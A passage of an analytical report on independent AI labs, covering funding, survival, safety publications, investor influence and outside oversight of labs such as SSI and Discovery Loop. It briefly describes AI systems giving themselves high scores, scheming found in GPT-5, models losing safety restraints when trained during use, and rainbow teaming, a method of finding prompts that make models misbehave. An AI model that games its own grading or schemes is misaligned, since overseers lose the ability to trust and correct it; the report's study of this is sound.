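The labs that lasted longest mostly spent little and had funders who weren't waiting to sell their shares. Cyc cost about $200 million over four decades, or roughly $5 million a year. Inflection raised more than seven times that $200 million in under two years. Cycorp also spent ten years inside a research consortium before it had to support itself, and then relied on contracts with government agencies and companies.

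Contracts kept Cycorp's staff employed, but a hospital that wants to search its patient records has no reason to pay for a machine that can also learn everything else. This may partly explain why Cycorp survived for so long without reaching its original goal.

Numenta lasted because Jeff Hawkins and his co-founders could pay for much of it themselves. When it needed a product, it sold software for running language models more efficiently on ordinary processors, although these models were quite unlike the brain-based system it had set out to build. Its brain research then moved to the Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit that has received money from the Gates Foundation. A nonprofit suits research on the cortex better because it doesn't have to promise anyone a profit.

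Goertzel's project survived by moving between organisations and sources of money. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, which raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens, and in 2026 he was looking for investors and business partners for OpenBGI. Each move took time away from research, but open code made the moves easier because nobody had to buy the software back from a failed company.

Survival is a poor measure of a lab's success. A lab on a small budget can avoid a sale for decades, but it can't train a large model, so it may never find out whether its ideas work at that scale.

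### What happened to the safety work

Most published safety work remained available when a lab changed course. GoodAI's workshop reports on avoiding an AI race are still public, but GoodAI no longer has a programme to develop the ideas in them.

Conjecture's most useful safety work, on sparse autoencoders, continued elsewhere after the researchers behind it left. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, many interpretability researchers left after the company turned to cognitive emulation, including Lee Sharkey, who had led the work. The early results were public, so other researchers could also build on them.

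Conjecture had also handled the finances of two programmes that train safety researchers, ARENA and the London branch of MATS. Both continued after Conjecture turned to other work. Refine, its own programme for independent researchers, ended after one group of five. Conjecture said that most of the five had come to understand alignment better, but that Refine had not produced the very different research plans it had hoped for.

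Conjecture's secret work, including the details of cognitive emulation, is the most likely to be lost. If that work was dangerous, losing it may be for the best. But some of it was probably harmless, or showed that an approach to safety didn't work, and another lab could now spend months finding out the same thing. A lab with secret work could reduce this waste by arranging in advance for a trusted outside group to review it if the lab closes.

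Hire-and-license deals create a different problem, because a lab's safety promises stay with the company when its researchers leave. Most of Inflection's staff had already gone to Microsoft by the time Inflection signed the Seoul commitments. Microsoft had signed them too, so Inflection's former researchers still worked for a company that had made the same promises. But a licence for a lab's technology doesn't automatically require the buyer to keep the lab's promises about how to use it.

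## Are the labs founded since 2024 different?

The labs founded since 2024 have far more money than nearly all the earlier ones, and many of their founders helped build leading AI systems at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. But like the earlier labs, most are betting on a new algorithm, and few have published anything about how they will make it safe.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. At launch, the company promised "one goal and one product" and a business model that would keep short-term commercial pressure away from the work, but it didn't explain the model. The Information pointed out at the time that without revenue SSI would need substantial outside capital.

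Investors fund Safe Superintelligence (SSI). SSI's *Updates* (2025) announces that it had raised $1 billion by September 2024, and in November 2025 Sutskever put the total at $3 billion. The data company PitchBook counted $7 billion before Nvidia invested in July 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Nvidia did not disclose what it paid, but Bloomberg reported $5 billion, according to Verdict. Adding that to Sutskever's figure gives $8 billion, and adding it to PitchBook's gives $12 billion. The lower total seems more likely, because for the higher one to be right, SSI would have had to raise another $4 billion between November 2025 and July 2026 without announcing it.

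SSI's staff count is also uncertain. LinkedIn showed 33 people there in July 2026, while Globes reported over 50 a month later. SSI is secretive, so some employees probably don't list it on LinkedIn.

SSI's chief executive, Gross, left for Meta after a year. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that Meta had offered to buy SSI while it was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever said he refused, but that Gross "in some sense said yes" and received money from Meta that he could use soon, instead of shares he might not be able to sell for years. He also said that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive, and Levy became president.

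### Sutskever's doubts about the straight shot

SSI had described its plan as a "straight shot": it would build superintelligence without selling weaker systems on the way. When Patel asked whether this was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still liked that SSI could stay out of the "rat race" of the market, but he said superintelligence might take a long time to build. He had also come to think that people needed to see powerful AI before they could prepare for it, because an essay about a future system is easy to put aside. He said this change of mind might affect SSI's plans, and that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release.

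He also compared superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can quickly become a programmer or a doctor. Putting it to work would therefore be part of its education. Patel pointed out that many copies could learn different jobs at once and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. The combined system might become superintelligent without redesigning itself.

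Sutskever wanted such a system to care about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier to achieve than care for humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so people might not count for much. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He added that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, although he wasn't sure how. OpenAI proposed such limits a year later.

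These are goals, and Sutskever said little about how SSI would reach them. He thinks alignment is hard partly because what today's models learn in one situation often fails in another. If a model learned human values as dependably as a teenager learns to drive, some of the problem might go away. He said he had ideas about how to achieve this but couldn't discuss them freely. He expected it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

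### The Nvidia deal, and what SSI has released

SSI and Nvidia announced a partnership in July 2026 that should increase SSI's compute tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). The companies will also work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms.

Eight months earlier, Sutskever had argued that SSI already had enough compute to prove its ideas. He noted that AlexNet, the image-recognition network he co-created in 2012, needed only two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Large labs also use much of their compute to serve customers. Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. He also doubted that SSI could tell the next transformer from a dead end without testing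 its ideas at large scale.

Sutskever had accepted that building the best system takes more compute than proving an idea, so the Nvidia deal is consistent with his view. But it suggests that SSI's ideas have reached the point where Patel's question matters.

SSI had released nothing by late November 2026, and it has no publicly known safety framework, safety evaluation or alignment research. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, found only funding rounds, leadership changes and compute deals on SSI's updates page.

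Investors had raised expectations of a release that summer. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast in early August that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, he didn't name the model or its maker, but others soon connected his post with SSI. SSI didn't release a model in August, or in October after another round of rumours. Both men's firms profit if SSI's value rises, so their hints were weak evidence.

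FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will release nothing before the end of 2028. It considers a research paper or public demonstration the most likely first release, at 30%, followed by a model that outsiders can use over the internet, at 24%.

### Thinking Machines Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Its technical approach is the least unusual of the group, since it trains large models and helps customers adapt them. It raised about $2 billion in its first round. Nvidia has since invested too, and it says the lab plans to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems, which would use about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces.

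Thinking Machines, a public benefit corporation, promised at its launch to prevent misuse of its models and to share code, data and methods that would help others with alignment research. It has published technical research and a tool for retraining open models, so outsiders can judge at least some of its work. Several co-founders have left for Meta or OpenAI, much as Gross left SSI.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. He is betting on reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). In April 2026, the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in Europe's largest seed round ever (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Four of the six "cofounders" it added by September had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

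Ineffable has no well-known safety policy, but Silver discussed the risks in a 2025 essay he wrote with Richard Sutton, then at Keen Technologies. They argued that an agent learning from experience could notice that people were unhappy and change its behaviour, and that developers could gradually correct a bad reward. They also admitted that such agents would act alone for long periods, giving people fewer chances to step in, and that systems relying less on human data might be harder to understand.

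### AMI Labs, Ndea and Astera

Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs in Paris, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026. He has long rejected the idea of general intelligence, so "general-AI lab" is an awkward label for his company, but "AMI" stands for advanced machine intelligence and the ambition is similar. LeCun thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world. He wants to train world models, which predict a simplified version of what will happen next. If a cup is sliding off a table, the model should predict that it will fall and perhaps break, but not the shape of every splinter.

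François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests while at Google, founded Ndea with Mike Knoop in January 2025. Ndea works on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples. There are too many possible programs to try them all, so a neural network guides the search. OpenCog's MOSES, which evolved small programs, had a similar aim but much weaker guidance. Ndea has not disclosed its funding and has no known safety policy.

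Vicarious co-founder Dileep George is still looking for principles of intelligence in the brain at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Astera has also supported Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who has published extensively on how to align an AI that learns the way a brain does. Few labs can cite published safety research that fits their own technical approach so closely, although Byrnes began his work before George's programme existed.

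### Labs that automate AI research

A fast-growing group of startups wants AI to do AI research. The best known is Discovery Loop. Jeff Dean, who had worked at Google for more than 25 years, founded it in August 2026 with his colleagues Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company's systems propose an experiment, run it, learn from the result and try again. Radical Ventures, one of its investors, says on its *Discovery Loop* page that the company is starting with machine-learning research and is its own first customer.

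According to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026), Discovery Loop had 43 people and $1.2 billion by December, and its agents had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops". Dean also wrote that the team was at least ten times as productive per person as others it had seen, but didn't say how he measured this. The company is a public benefit corporation. Dean's announcement doesn't mention safety.

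Recursive Superintelligence, which Richard Socher started with seven co-founders, is pursuing self-improvement more openly. Some of its founders have experience in safety testing. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, another investor's page, credits them with pioneering "rainbow teaming", a way of finding many different prompts that make a model misbehave. A program sorts prompts into a grid by topic and style of attack, alters them, and keeps the most effective one in each square. That work came before the company, and skill at testing language models doesn't show that the founders can control a system that rewrites itself.

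None of these startups had achieved recursive self-improvement in the strict sense by August 2026, according to *本周AI项目推荐* (樊, 2026), a Chinese survey of seven of them. Strict self-improvement requires an AI to improve the method for making the next AI, which must then inherit the improvement and use it to make a still better one. 樊 divides the process into four steps: proposing a change, carrying it out, checking whether it helped, and keeping what worked. 樊 considers checking the most important, because a system that grades its own work may give itself high scores and then build on its mistakes.

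The startups differ a lot here:

- INT21 has AI write the low-level programs that run on AI chips. A clock can measure whether a program is faster, and one of INT21's ran 1.24 to 1.59 times as fast as an expert's version.
- rekursiv.ai ran 235 experiments on one of Chollet's puzzle tests and raised a single model's score from 44.9% to 71.4%. But a program it trained to check answers did much better on the training puzzles and lowered the score on the evaluation puzzles by two percentage points.
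- Inherent, a public benefit corporation in London with $50 million, trained a model to reproduce results from research papers. One language model wrote the marking scheme and another gave the marks. The company compared these marks with 117 rankings by 20 human experts.
- Core Automation, which the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek founded in March 2026, plans to automate its own laboratory. Companies of this kind publish the least, as 樊 notes.

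Rekursiv.ai deserves credit for publishing its failure, which is a small version of a serious problem. An AI that a lab uses to judge whether another AI is safe may also do well on familiar cases and badly on new ones.

### The labs compared

| Lab | Technical bet | Reported money | Legal form | Known safety publications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed; more reliable learning, with ideas from the brain | Probably about $8 billion | Company | None |
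| Thinking Machines Lab | Large models that customers can adapt | Over $2 billion | Public benefit corporation | General commitments at its launch |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion | Company | None from the company; a founder's earlier essay discusses risks |
| AMI Labs | World models | About $1 billion | Company | None from the company; its founder proposed built-in guardrails in 2022 |
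| Ndea | Program synthesis guided by neural networks | Undisclosed | Company | None |
| Astera's programme | Principles of the brain | Over $1 billion committed | Nonprofit | Research by Byrnes, separate from the programme |
| Discovery Loop | Automated research | $1.2 billion | Public benefit corporation | None |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Self-improving AI | Valued at $4.65 billion | Company | None from the company; founders' earlier work on safety testing |

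Most of these approaches resemble those of earlier labs. The Decoder reported that SSI is studying overlooked aspects of how the brain works, as Numenta did. Ineffable, like Keen, favors learning by trial and error, and the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was already planning a self-improving AI in 2001.

The newer labs have much larger budgets. Discovery Loop has about $28 million per person, over 80 times what GoodAI had per researcher. Its founders, unlike GoodAI's, have built systems that billions of people use. Small teams can also now give much of their programming to AI agents, so 43 people may run far more experiments than they could have in 2014.

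Larger budgets should make the results easier to interpret. When OpenCog stalled, nobody could tell whether the design was wrong or it had too little compute. If Ineffable spends $1 billion on reinforcement learning and makes no progress, lack of compute will be a much less plausible explanation.

### Does the money leave them independent?

No large technology company is known to own any of the companies in the table, so they all appear to pass the ownership test. SSI has also passed a harder test, because Sutskever turned down an offer from Meta. DeepMind's founders accepted an offer when they needed compute, and Adept's leaders went to Amazon when they faced another round of fundraising. A founder who has billions of dollars in funding and wants to keep working can refuse such offers.

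The same few companies have invested in several of these labs. Alphabet has invested in SSI and Discovery Loop, and its venture arm, GV, has backed Recursive. Nvidia has invested in both SSI and Thinking Machines. Alphabet has a stake in the work of some researchers who left Google, and it may profit whichever approach works. A minority stake can give an investor information, a board seat or first refusal in a sale, but not control. Outsiders can't tell which of these Alphabet has, because the labs don't publish their agreements with investors.

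Chips create a more direct dependence. Globes expects SSI to spend much of Nvidia's investment on Nvidia processors. That would tie SSI to Nvidia more than an ordinary purchase would, because moving research from one kind of chip to another takes months of engineering. The deal did, however, reduce SSI's dependence on Google, a competitor of SSI.

Investors' patience may be the tightest limit. Venture funds usually aim to return their investors' money within about ten years, but Sutskever's forecast extends to 20. Staying out of the market can help for as long as investors believe in the founder. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* jokes that a company with no product is safe, because nobody can judge it on its product or revenue. But an investor who bought in at a $32 billion valuation eventually needs someone to pay more, and a lab with no sales can only persuade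 that buyer with a breakthrough or rumours of one.

Being a public benefit corporation helps less than it may seem. In Delaware, where many American startups register, only shareholders can sue the directors of these companies for neglecting the public benefit, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares. The founders also define what the benefit is. According to Dean, Discovery Loop wants people to benefit from scientific and technical advances "much faster", so a director who took the mission seriously might well vote to speed up.

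Astera is the most independent of the group because it is a nonprofit with no shareholders, and its main patron doesn't expect a return. However, it depends on that patron, as GoodAI depended on Marek Rosa.

### Could they build something safer?

The case for these labs is that the large ones have all settled on similar methods, which would be very expensive to change. Sutskever complained to Patel that the field had "more companies than ideas". If large language models have a flaw that nobody can fix, a lab with no customers could start again more easily than a company that sells them.

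LeCun's proposal is the clearest example of a different design. In his 2022 paper on autonomous machine intelligence, a system uses its world model to predict the results of each possible plan, and then picks the plan with the lowest total cost:

cost of a plan = (how far it falls short of the task) + (penalties for breaking guardrails)

The designers write some of the penalties, and training can't change them. A kitchen robot might have a large penalty for moving a knife quickly near a person. If the fastest way to chop onions takes the knife past a child, the penalty makes a slower plan score better. A language model has no fixed penalties like this, since its good behaviour comes from the same training as the rest of its behaviour.

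The guardrails work only if the world model predicts the harm and the designers thought to forbid it. A robot that doesn't predict that the child is about to run in will calculate no penalty. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces applies here, because a planner that searches many plans is good at finding the ones its designers forgot to forbid. This seems manageable for a kitchen robot, but it leaves the original problem unsolved for a superintelligence.

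Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025, has a more modest plan. Its "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability that another system's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). For example, if a company set the limit at 1% and Scientist AI estimated a 3% chance that someone still needed a folder of old files, it would stop an agent from deleting the folder. Lowering the limit would prevent more accidents but also block more useful work. Large labs could use Scientist AI without changing their own models, which is how small labs have usually had influence.

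Little of the new money goes to this sort of work. LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. Discovery Loop's first round was 40 times that amount.

SSI's approach is harder to assess. If unreliable generalisation causes much of the alignment problem, a better learning algorithm would improve both safety and capability, and SSI would be right to pursue them together. But a system that generalises well could also apply a bad goal more consistently, and it could understand what people value without caring about it, as a con artist does.

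A system that never stops learning would also be harder to test. Developers usually test a model whose connections no longer change, then release that same model. If SSI's system learned new jobs after passing its tests, the results would describe an earlier version of it. Globes reports that earlier attempts to train models during use sometimes made them lose their safety restraints. Unnamed experts told the newspaper that SSI had solved this, but they were guessing about a model that nobody has shown in public.

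### Who can check?

The strongest argument against these labs is their secrecy, and SSI is the extreme case. Labs have decent reasons for secrecy, since every competitor, including reckless ones, would learn of a published breakthrough within days. Conjecture kept secrets for the same reason, but it published its rules for secrecy and a fair amount of alignment research. SSI has raised hundreds of times as much money and published neither.

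Large labs are far from transparent, but they release models, and outsiders find faults in them. Apollo Research could report on scheming in GPT-5 because OpenAI gave it access. Outsiders can't test a model that is only rumoured to exist. The law doesn't make up for this, because the strictest American duties apply only to developers with large revenues.

Automated research makes oversight harder even inside a lab. Discovery Loop's 5,000 loops in under four months come to roughly 45 a day, or about one a day per current staff member. People could still look at each one, at least briefly. If the company ran a hundred times as many, it would have to rely on AI systems to identify the ones that mattered, and a mistake in those systems could pass through many rounds of improvement before anyone noticed.

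Investors are unlikely to do the checking, even though some are experts. Discovery Loop's investors include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned about the dangers of AI for years. A small shareholder has no right to inspect a lab's experiments, and a large one usually wants to know whether the technology works. Nvidia, for example, examined SSI's research and then wanted to sell it more chips.

SSI let a supplier see its most closely guarded work without publishing any of it, so it could let a government safety institute or an independent testing group see it on the same terms. Without describing the algorithm, these visitors could report whether SSI has a written plan for testing its system and has set a level of risk at which it would stop. Recursive and Discovery Loop could do the same, preferably before their systems start changing faster than visitors can follow.
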